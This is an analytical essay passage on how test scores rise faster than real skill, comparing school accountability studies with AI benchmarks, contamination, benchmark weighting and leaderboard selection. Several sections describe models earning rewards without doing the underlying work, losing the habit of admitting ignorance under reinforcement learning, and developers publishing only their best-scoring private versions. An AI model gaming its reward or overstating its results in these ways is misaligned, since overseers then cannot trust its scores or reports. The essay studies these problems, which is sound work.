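Under the federal law, however, Dee and Jacob found no evidence that reading improved, although schools had added mainly reading lessons. Mathematics improved with little extra time, so lesson time is evidently a poor guide to effort. Teachers may have used the same mathematics hours better, and the law also led districts to spend about $570 more per pupil each year. Reading may depend more on vocabulary and general knowledge, some of which children pick up in the science and history lessons that schools were cutting. Nobody has shown that this is why reading scores stayed flat, but if it is, those cuts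 worked against the extra reading lessons.

Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz, in *Under Pressure*, compared similar schools under different amounts of pressure. They could do this because state rules differed, so a school that was almost certain to pass in one state might have been at risk in another. Pressure had neutral or positive effects on children's enjoyment of learning and on their results in no-stakes tests of reading, mathematics and science, despite the fear that science would suffer. Dee and colleagues report that the gains in reading and science reached 0.07 standard deviations in schools near the passing line. Teachers without tenure in the tested grades also worked longer hours than their peers, which is the extra total effort that the two-subject model predicts.

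That result weakens the case against the law, at least for science. If pupils learn as much science in fewer minutes, either the lost minutes taught them little or better reading and mathematics made up for the loss. The study didn't test history, art or music, so the result is less reassuring about those subjects. A multiple-choice science test may also miss some of what pupils lose when a class stops doing experiments.

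Dee and colleagues estimate that the mathematics gain alone would raise a child's later earnings by about 1.8%, worth at least $13,300 at age nine. Eight years of extra spending come to less than $5,000. Besides the caveats they list, the calculation puts no value on the lost science and social studies lessons. If those lessons were worth something, the true return is lower, though only a large loss would cancel the benefit.

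### After 2015

In December 2015 Congress replaced the law with the Every Student Succeeds Act. The yearly reading and mathematics tests continue, but states now decide how to rate schools and what to do about weak ones. Their ratings must include at least one measure of school quality other than test results, and many states chose the share of pupils who are often absent.

The National Survey of Science and Mathematics Education found little sign in 2018 that science had regained class time after federal penalties weakened. Classes from kindergarten to third grade averaged 18 minutes of science a day, compared with 57 of mathematics and 89 of reading. In 2012 the figures had been 19, 54 and 89. The survey came early, since most states had only just begun using their new ratings. But the annual tests remained, as did timetables, textbooks and teachers' habits, so weaker penalties would not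 necessarily restore the time science lost under stronger ones.

### Choosing the weights in an AI benchmark

An AI developer also has limited time, staff and computing power, and its improvements are visible where a benchmark measures them. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to this case, with a benchmark designer in place of the school board and an AI laboratory in place of the teacher. The designer announces how much each test item counts towards the total score. The laboratory then decides how much to spend on each way of improving its model, such as training on more text or on more worked examples.

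Most benchmarks count every item equally. Haupt and colleagues calculate that the weights that would produce the most good, once the laboratory has reacted to them, are v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw. The vector w lists how much society values improvement on each item. M measures how far the laboratory's efforts would move the items, including cases where work on one item helps or hurts another. Σ measures how much scores vary by chance, for example between two training runs with the same recipe, and r measures how strongly the laboratory dislikes risk.

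For a single item, the formula reduces to xw/(x + rs), where x is how easily the item improves, w is its social value and s is its random variation. If w and rs are both 1, an item that improves easily, with x = 4, should have a weight of 0.8. An item that is hard to improve, with x = 0.25, should have a weight of 0.2, because the laboratory would put little effort into it and the reward would depend mostly on luck. An item should count for more when people value it more, when effort improves it more easily and when its score varies less at random.

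For the teacher, the full formula gives reading a weight of 0.5, the same bonus as before, if science is impossible to score and each subject has an overlooked value of 1. So the designer should reduce the weight on a measured ability that competes with a valuable unmeasured one, even if the test of the measured ability is perfectly accurate.

Haupt and colleagues then examined OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice benchmarks. They estimated social value from a survey in which 1,500 workers said which of their tasks they would like AI to take over and where they wanted people to stay involved. A language model matched each test item to the five work activities it most resembled. The researchers estimated how easily performance on the items improves by comparing versions of a 4-billion-parameter model that had received different amounts of training. They measured random variation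 by comparing training runs of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their random starting point.

They found that few items match the work that people want AI to improve. Only 6% of the matches, weighted by strength, fell on activities where workers welcomed both automation and assistance, while 27–29% fell on activities where workers wanted little or no AI involvement. They also found that, for each of the 52 mathematics items compared, at least one general-knowledge item served workers' wishes better.

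The third finding is the most relevant to where effort goes. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers, was the cheapest way to improve half of the items. Reinforcement learning was cheapest for about 35%, and pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, for 14%. The items that needed pretraining cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as those that responded best to fine-tuning. If every item counts equally, a laboratory that wants a higher total should therefore start with the items that fine-tuning can fix. Fourth, some benchmarks were much noisier than others. After adjusting for difficulty, HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible ending to a passage from options designed to fool models, had about three times the random variation of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

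The formula is more convincing than the ranking of benchmarks. The models in the study are far smaller than leading ones, and Haupt and colleagues say they can't tell which way that biases the results. They also acknowledge that workers' wishes leave out those of customers, students, scientists and anyone concerned about safety. The low value of mathematics depends on how a language model matched mathematics problems to jobs. It would also be wrong if practice in mathematics makes a model better at other things. The formula includes such spillovers in M, but the researchers did not estimate them or calculate a full set of best weights.

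The study also predicts how laboratories will act if they follow their incentives, but it does not observe any laboratory acting that way. Every OLMES item is multiple-choice, so even perfect weights would only shift effort among abilities that are already easy to score.

### What training on checkable answers does to other abilities

Training on verifiable rewards raises the same problem within a model, through shared parameters rather than limited time. Each round of training adjusts parameters that the model uses for everything, so a change that makes correct sums more likely may also make explanations clearer or more garbled. As with reading and science, the result depends on whether the abilities compete or support each other.

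There is some direct evidence that ease of checking guides developers' own effort. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on one of the first openly available reasoning models, explains that the company used little large-scale reinforcement learning for software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. R1 was consequently not much better than its predecessor on software engineering benchmarks, although it was far better at mathematics. Programs could check answers in both fields, but checking software was slow. That obstacle was temporary, and by late 2026 software had become one of the things that models do best, as METR's tests of long tasks show.

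The method also concentrates on problems that the model can solve some of the time. DeepSeek's algorithm has a model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt with the group's average. If three attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.375, so the right ones score 0.625 above it and the wrong ones 0.375 below, and the model learns from the difference. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. Chicago's teachers similarly concentrated on pupils near the pass mark. The consequences are milder for a model, because it may later improve enough to solve some of the problems that are too hard now, whereas a child who gets no help in fifth grade moves on to sixth without it.

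DeepSeek also saw an unrewarded quality deteriorate. It trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by rewarding only correct answers and a required format. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language. This slightly lowered performance on the scored problems, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people preferred the result.

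Models can lose the habit of admitting ignorance in a similar way. If a problem says that a train travelled 60 miles and asks for its speed, the right response is that the speed can't be determined without the time. That response is easy to check, but a model that trains only on answerable problems is never rewarded for it. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) found that such training could reduce the rate at which models declined unanswerable questions by more than 80%. Making one training problem in ten unanswerable restored much of the habit with little loss of accuracy.

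The damage may still be smaller in mathematics than in the instruction-following experiments by Yoon and colleagues, because a model has fewer ways to earn the reward without doing the work when it must solve a hard problem than when it must meet a word count.

Gains from training on one subject can spread to others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), by Huan, Li and colleagues, first reports tests of more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other kinds of task. These models differed in many ways, so the researchers then trained versions of a single model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. The versions trained by reinforcement learning improved on other tasks as well, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. The training method thus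 mattered as much as the subject, and rewarding a model only for mathematics did not necessarily narrow its abilities.

Many of those other tasks, including instruction following, still had automatic scoring. The *DeepSeek-R1* report compares performance on open-ended writing more directly. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a model judge compares two responses to an everyday request, R1 won 87.6% of its comparisons and its predecessor won 70.0%. DeepSeek credits large-scale reinforcement learning with benefits beyond reasoning. But the company had also trained R1 on writing examples and on rewards from models of human preference, so the checkable problems may have contributed little to the improvement. The cause of the later gains in code quality that METR's maintainers saw in Claude 4.5 Sonnet is similarly unclear, since outsiders don't know what Anthropic rewarded.

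These studies suggest that abilities decline most when using them lowers the reward, as admitting ignorance does when only answers score. Abilities that help a model earn the reward, such as working through a problem in steps, can improve and carry over to unscored tasks. Much ordinary writing neither helps much nor interferes much with earning the reward. To find out how training affects it, researchers could train one copy of a model only on checkable problems, leave another copy unchanged, and have people grade letters, lesson plans and advice from both without knowing which copy wrote them.

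## How scores rise faster than the skill they measure

When teachers rearrange their lessons around a test, scores on it usually go up. Some of the rise may come from learning the subject and some from learning the test, but the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) offered a way to think about the difference in *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*. Ho and Polikoff (2025) build on this line of work in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, which appears in the newest edition of the testing profession's handbook.

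### A test as a set of weighted elements

The framework treats a test as a collection of elements, which are anything that affects a pupil's score or matters to the conclusion people draw from it, such as solving linear equations, reading a graph or coping with multiple-choice questions. Each element has a test weight, which is how much the score changes when performance on that element changes, and a target weight, which is how much the element matters to the ability people want to know about.

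*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) expresses the test weight of element i as the partial derivative ∂S/∂pᵢ, where S is the score and p₁, p₂ and so on are the performances it depends on. Nobody can state the target weights this exactly, because few people could say how much geometry matters to them compared with algebra.

A short test gives no weight to most of what matters in a broad subject, and some weight to things that don't matter, such as the layout of the questions. When little depends on the score, this does limited harm, because pupils who are good at the tested topics tend to be good at the others too. But preparing for the test can make performance on the tested topics a poor guide to performance on the rest.

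Reallocation makes scores rise faster than skill by moving effort from elements that matter but have a low weight in the test to elements with a high weight. Suppose mathematics consists of ten equally important topics, and a test covers four of them equally. Teachers spend more time on those four. Performance on them rises by 20 points out of 100, and performance on the other six falls by 5. The score rises by 20, but average performance across all ten topics rises by only 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−5) = 5.

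Coaching uses details of the test that don't matter for the target. Suppose 8 of those 20 points come from format tricks, such as ruling out unlikely answers in multiple-choice questions. The pupils have then really improved by 12 points on the four tested topics, and the target rises by 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × (−5) = 1.8.

| | Share of the test | Share of the target | Rise in marks | Rise in skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
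| Four tested topics | 100% | 40% | 20 | 12 |
| Six untested topics | 0% | 60% | Not tested | −5 |
| Whole subject | | | 20 | 1.8 |

The score can rise faster than the target even if pupils get no worse on the untested topics. If their performance on those topics had stayed the same and nobody had used tricks, the target would have risen by 8 and the score by 20. The score would have been right only if pupils had improved just as much on the untested topics.

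Reallocation and coaching also mislead people about different things. After reallocation, a pupil who does well on the tested algebra has learned that algebra, but people may wrongly assume that she has improved as much at everything else. After coaching, even her algebra result may be too high. Koretz and Béguin give an example from a guide to the Massachusetts tenth-grade test. The guide tells pupils that questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually have whole-number answers, so they can rely on triangles with sides in the ratio 3:4:5 or 5:12:13. A pupil who memorises those ratios can find the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 6 and 8, but the ratios don't help her if the other sides are 4 and 5.

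Such advice works because tests are predictable. For instance, test writers may always draw graphs that slope upwards, although the direction doesn't matter. Some of this repetition comes from shortages of time, money or imagination. Some is deliberate, because similar tests are easier to compare from one year to the next, but that similarity also helps tutors guess what will come up.

Koretz expects real gains when teachers work harder, teach for longer or find better methods, and he thinks a few minutes spent showing young children how to fill in a machine-read answer sheet can make their scores more accurate. But contrary to a common view, he thinks a test that matches the official curriculum can still produce inflated scores. Matching lessons to the test is still reallocation, and its effect depends on how important the omitted material is.

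### The same test four years later

To find out how much of a gain is real, researchers need a second test that measures the same skills but that pupils have not prepared for. For *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) used a commercial multiple-choice test that a large, poor urban district in the United States had replaced with a similar one after 1986. In 1990 they gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

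The results are in grade equivalents, which express a score as a school year and month. The district tested in spring, when the national median for third-graders was 3.7.

| Year | Test | Mathematics score of the median school |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, given again | 3.83 |

Scores dropped when the new test replaced the old one and recovered within a few years, but the recovery overstated how much mathematics pupils had learned. In 1990, pupils scored about four months lower on the old test than pupils had in 1986. Even that result was inflated, because the old test compared pupils with an earlier national sample that was easier to outscore. After correcting for this, the researchers put the median school at a grade equivalent of 3.7 on the old test, six months below its score on the new test, which teachers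 were now preparing pupils for.

Children might have made less effort on a test that didn't count. To check, the researchers gave a separate group of about 135 pupils a parallel form of the district's current test, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official one. This test didn't count either, yet the median mathematics result was at the 78th percentile both times, and the medians in reading and vocabulary moved by only two percentile points. Practice on the official test could have hidden some loss of effort, but the two effects would have had to cancel almost exactly in all three subjects.

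Another group of pupils took a test that covered the same content as the district's but used different kinds of questions, including open-ended ones. Because such questions are harder for everyone, the researchers adjusted the scores using results from two other districts. The pupils still scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics and 7 lower in reading than on the official test.

The evidence on reading was less consistent. Scores on the old test had fallen by four months since 1986, as in mathematics. But the median school did about equally well on the old and new reading tests in 1990. Reading scores had hardly recovered after the switch to the new test, so there was little rise to explain.

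Schools also varied widely around the medians. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower in mathematics on the old test than on the new one, and one of them scored more than three years lower. The new test's scale stretched out high scores, which may explain some of these differences. Changes in the school population don't explain the overall decline, since the proportion of minority pupils barely changed on average.

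The study covered one grade in one district, and districts that agree to such a study may be unusual. Another district pulled out weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified. But the pressure in the district that stayed was mild by later standards. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, recalls that its teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced none of the tangible penalties that later became common.

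### Kentucky and Texas in the 1990s

Few researchers have been able to repeat an old test, so most have instead used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils in each state and has no direct consequences for their schools.

In the early 1990s, Kentucky began rewarding and penalising schools for their results on a new state test. The test was meant to measure much the same skills as NAEP, so scores on the two should have moved roughly together. But between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test and slipped slightly on NAEP, Koretz told a Washington audience (Cech, 2008, *Testing Expert Sees ‘Illusions of Progress’ Under NCLB*). In a 1998 study, Koretz and Sheila Barron had put the state gain at about three quarters of a standard deviation, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 77th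 in two years.

Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed Kentucky's teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. The teachers attributed the early score gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. They had also made broad changes to their teaching, so some of the gains may still have reflected real learning.

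Texas attracted more attention because commentators were calling its results a miracle. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on the state test with gains on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial group. On NAEP, the gains were 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, similar to gains in the rest of the country.

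The gap between black and white pupils grew slightly on NAEP but shrank on the state test, until it was about half the size of the NAEP gap. A few pupils had reached the top score on the state test and couldn't show further improvement, which would narrow the gap artificially. Other studies had found that teachers in low-scoring schools did more test preparation, which would also narrow it. Klein and colleagues could not tell how much each contributed.

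Klein and colleagues also studied about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, who took the state test and then three other tests a few weeks later. Scores on two tests of related skills usually correlate more strongly when averaged by school, because errors in individual pupils' scores cancel out. That happened with the three extra tests. For example, the correlation between the extra mathematics test and one of the science tests was 0.55 among pupils and 0.78 among schools. But the correlation between the extra mathematics test and the state mathematics test was 0.46 among pupils and only 0.02 among schools. One possible reason is that schools had raised their state scores by very different amounts without changing the underlying skills to match. Klein and colleagues had not chosen the 20 schools to represent Texas, however, and were reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

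Some of the improvement in Texas was real. Fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than they did nationwide. The state test showed a still larger gain in mathematics, though over slightly different years, but its results also wrongly suggested a similar success in reading.

### State tests and the national test since 2009

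The cases from the 1990s became famous because the gaps were so large. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) gives a more typical picture by covering every state over a longer period. It compares two-year changes on state tests with changes on NAEP for the same state, grade and subject. It excludes the pandemic years, cases where a state had changed its test or pass marks, and cases with too little data, which leaves 628 comparisons between 2009 and 2024.

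State test scores rose by an average of 0.060 standard deviations every two years, while scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) rose by 0.014. The difference in growth was about 0.045 overall and has been 0.049 since 2015, a period in which state tests on average showed progress while NAEP showed a slight decline. Earlier studies of smaller groups of states found a difference of 0.08.

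A difference of 0.05 standard deviations is small, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. If it continued for ten years, it would reach a quarter of a standard deviation, as much as many school reformers hope to achieve, but states often replace their tests before such a gap can build up.

The researchers don't say what caused the difference. Pupils may have learned more of what their own state's curriculum stresses than of what NAEP covers. In the weighted framework, the two tests would then have different weights, and whether the excess counts as inflation would depend on the target. An official checking whether schools are teaching the state curriculum might accept the state figure, while a parent who wants to know whether children read better has more reason to prefer NAEP.

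The abstract of *Two Watches* puts the correlation between the two sets of changes at 0.47 since 2009 and 0.61 since 2015, while the introduction gives a range of 0.6 to 0.9. The abstract's figures assume that state averages contain no error from matching one year's test to the next or from reconstructing averages out of broad grade bands. As the researchers allow for more of this error, the correlation since 2015 rises from 0.61 to 0.87, so the abstract's figures are best read as minimums. The average excess of 0.05 hardly changes under any of these assumptions.

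Their results also show how much of an unusually large gain on a state test to expect on NAEP. Since 2015, the covariance between state and NAEP changes has been 0.00168 and the variance of state changes about 0.0075, a ratio of 0.22. If a state's score on its own test rises by 0.10 standard deviations more than the average state's, the best guess is that its NAEP score rises by only about 0.02 more than average.

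A discounted state score is still useful. The researchers estimate that using it to predict the change gives a typical error of 0.025, compared with 0.046 for NAEP's own measure. NAEP is more trustworthy on average, but it tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each grade and subject, so chance affects its results more than those of state tests, which cover nearly every pupil.

### Lax security as another explanation

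In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps (2010) argues that education researchers have blamed the wrong cause for inflated test scores. The title refers to a fictional town where all the children are above average. In 1987 John Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, found that every American state reported elementary school results above the national average. He suspected dishonesty. Schools could buy these tests, read the questions in advance, give the same version every year and even mark it themselves.

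Phelps points out that nearly all the tests Cannell studied had no formal consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. Researchers who blamed high stakes were counting newspaper coverage as a stake, and by that definition almost every test has high stakes. The criticism is fair because testing whether stakes cause inflation requires some low-stakes tests for comparison. It also implies that removing formal penalties would not be enough to prevent score inflation.

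Phelps's own figures support his case less well. Using Cannell's data, he calculated how far each state's scores were above the national midpoint, then subtracted the amount its NAEP results could justify. The excess averaged 11.4 percentage points in 13 states with high-stakes tests and 8.2 in 12 states without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was 10.6 points in 12 states with lax security and 8.9 in six states with tight security. The difference by stakes is larger than the difference by security and is based on more states.

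Neither comparison is a fair test, because high stakes and tight security tended to occur together. Eight of the ten states with tight security had high-stakes tests. If high stakes raise scores artificially and tight security holds them down, each effect would partly hide the other.

Phelps also dismisses the 1991 study as an experiment in an unnamed district with unnamed tests. But the study gives evidence against one version of his explanation, that teachers leaked the questions. If they had, pupils should have done noticeably worse on a parallel form of the test with different questions, and they did not. They did worse only when they took a different test, which suggests they had been prepared for a type of test. Leaks could still have been common elsewhere, including Texas, where teachers gave the state test to their own pupils.

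For his other argument, Phelps cites a review of 21 studies, which found that coaching raised scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, by only 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal section and 0.16 in mathematics. The Nonpartisan Education Review later repeated that experiments find modest effects, not the very large ones Koretz describes. These results make it unlikely that format tricks alone produced a gain like Kentucky's. They don't rule out reallocation, because a school can change what a child studies all year in a way that a short commercial course can't.

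### New questions for AI benchmarks

AI researchers can check a benchmark much as Koretz and colleagues checked the district, by writing new questions to match the old ones. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, did this for GSM8K, the set of arithmetic word problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The new problems resembled the old ones in the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them.

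The worst-affected models scored about eight percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and some model families did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K problems tended to drop more, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, so memorisation probably explains part of the difference. Even the affected models could solve many problems they had never seen. GSM8K is now too easy to separate leading models, and these results are useful mainly for showing how scores become inflated.

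IFBench allows a similar comparison for IFEval, the test of countable instructions. Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues introduced IFBench in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) because they thought developers had fitted their models to IFEval's 25 types of instruction. IFBench has 58 new types, and leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it. In the results Alibaba Cloud published in early 2026, the six models that score 91% to 95% on IFEval score about 58% to 77% on IFBench.

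Those gaps overstate the inflation, because the new instructions are harder as well as less familiar. Koretz and colleagues could adjust for harder questions by testing children in other districts. IFBench has no obvious comparison group, since nearly every recent model has had some training on instructions like IFEval's.

Comparing gains avoids some of this difficulty. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, on verifiable rewards for many kinds of constraints. Its score rose from 82.4% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 28.9% to 45.9% on IFBench, so it had evidently learned something that carried over to instructions it had not practised.

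Much of the gain was real if the target is the ability to obey countable instructions, but it may be inflation if the target is good answers, since answers got worse in similar training run by Yoon and colleagues.

### Test questions in the training data

A language model may have read a benchmark's questions and answers, because developers train models on vast amounts of text from the web, where researchers publish benchmarks. This is called contamination. In Koretz's example of the 40-word vocabulary test, the closest equivalent is the lesson on each word just before the test.

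Chunyuan Deng and colleagues looked for signs of data contamination in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024). They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, hid one wrong answer in each and asked models to supply it. A well-informed person could work out the right answer but would rarely guess the exact wording of a wrong one. ChatGPT reproduced the hidden option word for word 52% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 57% of the time. Some options are easy to guess from the others, as when three of them are consecutive numbers, but such guesses are unlikely to account for matches on more than half the questions.

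Contamination shows that a score could be inflated, but not by how much. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) reviews attempts to measure the effect in older models. On SciEval, a science benchmark, GPT-4 answered 65% of the published physics questions correctly but only 26% of freshly generated ones. The fresh questions may have been harder, so memorization may not explain the whole 39-point gap. Another study Fodor cites compared the GPT-3 models' scores on benchmarks from before and after their training, and attributed about 20 percentage points of their performance to having seen similar tasks.

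Models can also score higher after training on practice questions that are not on the test. In research that Fodor describes, training models on such questions for several reading and question-answering benchmarks doubled their performance on those benchmarks. Training for some benchmarks made performance on others worse, much as with the untested topics in the arithmetic example.

The format of a question can also affect scores. Fodor reports a study in which changing the order of multiple-choice answers altered models' accuracy by up to 25 percentage points. The order has a target weight of zero, since a model that can identify Canberra as the capital of Australia should do so whether it is option A or option D. A developer could raise a model's score by training it to handle one particular layout, which would be coaching in Koretz's sense.

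This evidence does not fully support Fodor's conclusion that benchmark scores are not a reliable guide to models' general abilities. The studies show that some scores on public tests were too high, and the models they tested are several generations old. The studies also can't show how much of the later progress was real, because a model that memorises old questions may also have become better at new ones, and GSM1k found models that had done both.

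### Rankings that held on new images

A benchmark can remain useful after years of heavy use. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for most of the 2010s researchers competed to build models that could name the main object in each one. Thousands of papers reported results on the same test images, so many people suspected that researchers had gradually fitted their models to them.

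Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected 10,000 new photographs, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which at first looks like serious score inflation.

But the models stayed in almost the same order, and each percentage point a better model gained on the old images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. The same held for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new images for each point on the old. If researchers had been exploiting quirks of the old images, newer models should have gained less on the new images than on the old. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

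Logan Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of the 11.7-point drop to a statistical error in matching the new photographs to the old ones for difficulty. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), they estimated that correcting the error reduced the drop to 3.6 points.

A lower score on a new test is therefore weak evidence of inflation unless there is some check on whether the new test is harder. The district study and GSM1k both had such a check (people found GSM1k's problems about as easy as the originals), but IFBench did not.

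ImageNet's gains probably held up because researchers trained their models on other photographs and used the test images only to compare results. Developers learn far less about a test from using its scores to choose among models than from training a model on its questions. Language model developers can also keep test questions out of the training data, but this is harder when the data include much of the web. Recht's result also covers only new photographs of the same kind, so it can't show that the models would recognise a chair lying on its side in a dark room.

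### Cheating, exclusion and selective disclosure

Scores can rise without any learning when teachers change their pupils' answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for this kind of cheating in several years of test results from Chicago. They searched for classes with sudden gains that vanished the next year, and for improbable blocks of identical answers. They estimated that serious cheating by staff occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and found that it became more common when the incentives to raise scores grew. When the city later retested suspected classes, their scores fell sharply.

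Cheating on that scale would raise a city's average only slightly. If staff in 5% of classes added a full school year of ten months to their pupils' scores, the average would rise by half a month. In the 1991 district, the median school's mathematics score was too high by about six months. Cheating would have had to be far more common there than Jacob and Levitt's minimum for Chicago to explain an error that large.

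A school can also raise its average by keeping weak pupils out of the test, and even an audit test is vulnerable to this. Kentucky's fourth-grade reading average on NAEP rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, a gain of 5.9 points with a standard error of 2.1. Over the same period, the share of pupils excluded rose from 3.9% to 8.9%, according to Wise's re-analysis of the results. If the additional 5% would have scored 40 points below the others, including them would have cut the gain to about 3.8 points, which is less than twice the standard error and no longer statistically significant.

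Researchers used the excluded children's results on Kentucky's own reading test to estimate how they might have done on NAEP. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports their conclusion that the gain was as large as first announced. Although NAEP was meant to be a check on the state test, the method depends mainly on how the excluded pupils compared with the rest, and inflation that affected both groups equally would not change that comparison. In Texas, Klein and colleagues cite evidence that schools were excluding more pupils with disabilities while the national rate was falling, so even the modest NAEP gains there may be slightly too high.

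An AI developer can inflate its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Shivalika Singh and colleagues examined this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous responses to a question and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. They found that a few companies could test unreleased models privately and choose which results to make public. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

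Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If each rating has a typical chance error of 10 points, the highest of 27 will on average be about 20 points above the true level. In practice, versions differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is usually real. Votes cast after release reduce the error, but they can't correct the rating of a model that the public never receives. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the site, while the version people could download later ranked about thirty places lower.

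Companies whose models appeared more often on the site also collected more of its questions, which they could use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. In an experiment, adding data from the site to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did not improve its score on MMLU. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and defended private testing as a way to find out which version people prefer. That use is reasonable if the company releases the version it tested and readers know how many others it tried.

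## Audit tests and unfamiliar items as a remedy

A tutor can tell pupils to memorise the 3:4:5 triangle only because next year's questions will probably resemble last year's. Koretz and Béguin consider this predictability the core problem behind score inflation. The obvious remedy is to ask questions that pupils and their teachers did not expect. If pupils do about as well on these as on the familiar ones, the gains are probably real.

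### A separate test with less at stake

The 1991 district study and the comparisons with NAEP used a separate, low-stakes audit test. Good audit tests are hard to find. NAEP covers only three grades and doesn't run every year, and Ho and Polikoff call it "low-stakes, but not no-stakes". If officials cared enough about their state's NAEP results to steer lessons towards the test, it would become less useful as an audit.

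Pupils may also make little effort on a test that doesn't count. Koretz and Béguin mention a high school trial in which most pupils left the difficult open-ended questions blank. Low effort is less of a problem when comparing trends, provided it stays equally low from year to year.

People also disagree about what a mismatch between the two tests means. After the No Child Left Behind Act, NAEP's governing board asked a panel how to use the test as a check on state results. The panel decided that "any amount of growth on the National Assessment" should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because the tests differ in format and difficulty. By that rule, a very small rise on NAEP would confirm a very large one on the state test. Koretz and Béguin object that format is rarely part of what people want to measure, so a gain that disappears when the format changes is evidence against the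 gain.

### Unfamiliar questions inside the main test

Koretz and Béguin proposed building the check into the high-stakes test itself, which they call a self-monitoring assessment. Most questions are of the usual kind, and a few are audit items that avoid the usual patterns. The same pupils answer both kinds in one sitting, so differences in effort or in who takes the test matter much less.

A content audit item covers something that belongs to the target but that the test normally omits. A style audit item covers a familiar topic in an unfamiliar way. If the graphs on a test always slope upwards, a style item might show one that slopes downwards. Style can affect how hard a question is. In a study of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, people found mathematics questions easier when the questions closely resembled earlier ones than when they shared only the mathematics with them.

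Audit items may simply be harder than the others, so a lower score on them proves little. The evaluator needs to know how large the gap would be without coaching, and the best time to find out is the test's first year, before anyone has had a chance to study it. Testers can then use a standard model of test answers, in which the probability of a right answer is

P = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β))).

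Here θ is the pupil's proficiency, β is the question's difficulty, α is how sharply success depends on proficiency, and γ is the chance of guessing correctly. If α is 1, γ is 0.25, and θ and β are both 0 for a typical pupil and question, the pupil has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, whether the question is ordinary or an audit item.

A year later, pupils get 75% of the ordinary questions right but still 62.5% of the audit items. If their proficiency had risen, they would have improved on both. Instead, the ordinary questions have become easier for them, as if β had fallen from 0 to −0.69.

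Without audit items, the state would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion. To put two years' results on one scale, states repeat some questions and assume that their difficulty stays fixed. A state that did so here would have reported a 0.69 rise in proficiency, although pupils had learned nothing that helped with the audit items.

Koretz and Béguin describe five designs, which differ mainly in when the audit items enter the test.

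| When the audit items enter | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First year, same items every year | Shows how hard they are before any coaching | Designers must guess what will become predictable, and tutors can study the audit items too |
| First year, several sets used in turn | Harder to prepare for | Designers must still guess |
| After a few years | Designers can see what tutors exploit | Inflation up to that point can't be measured directly |
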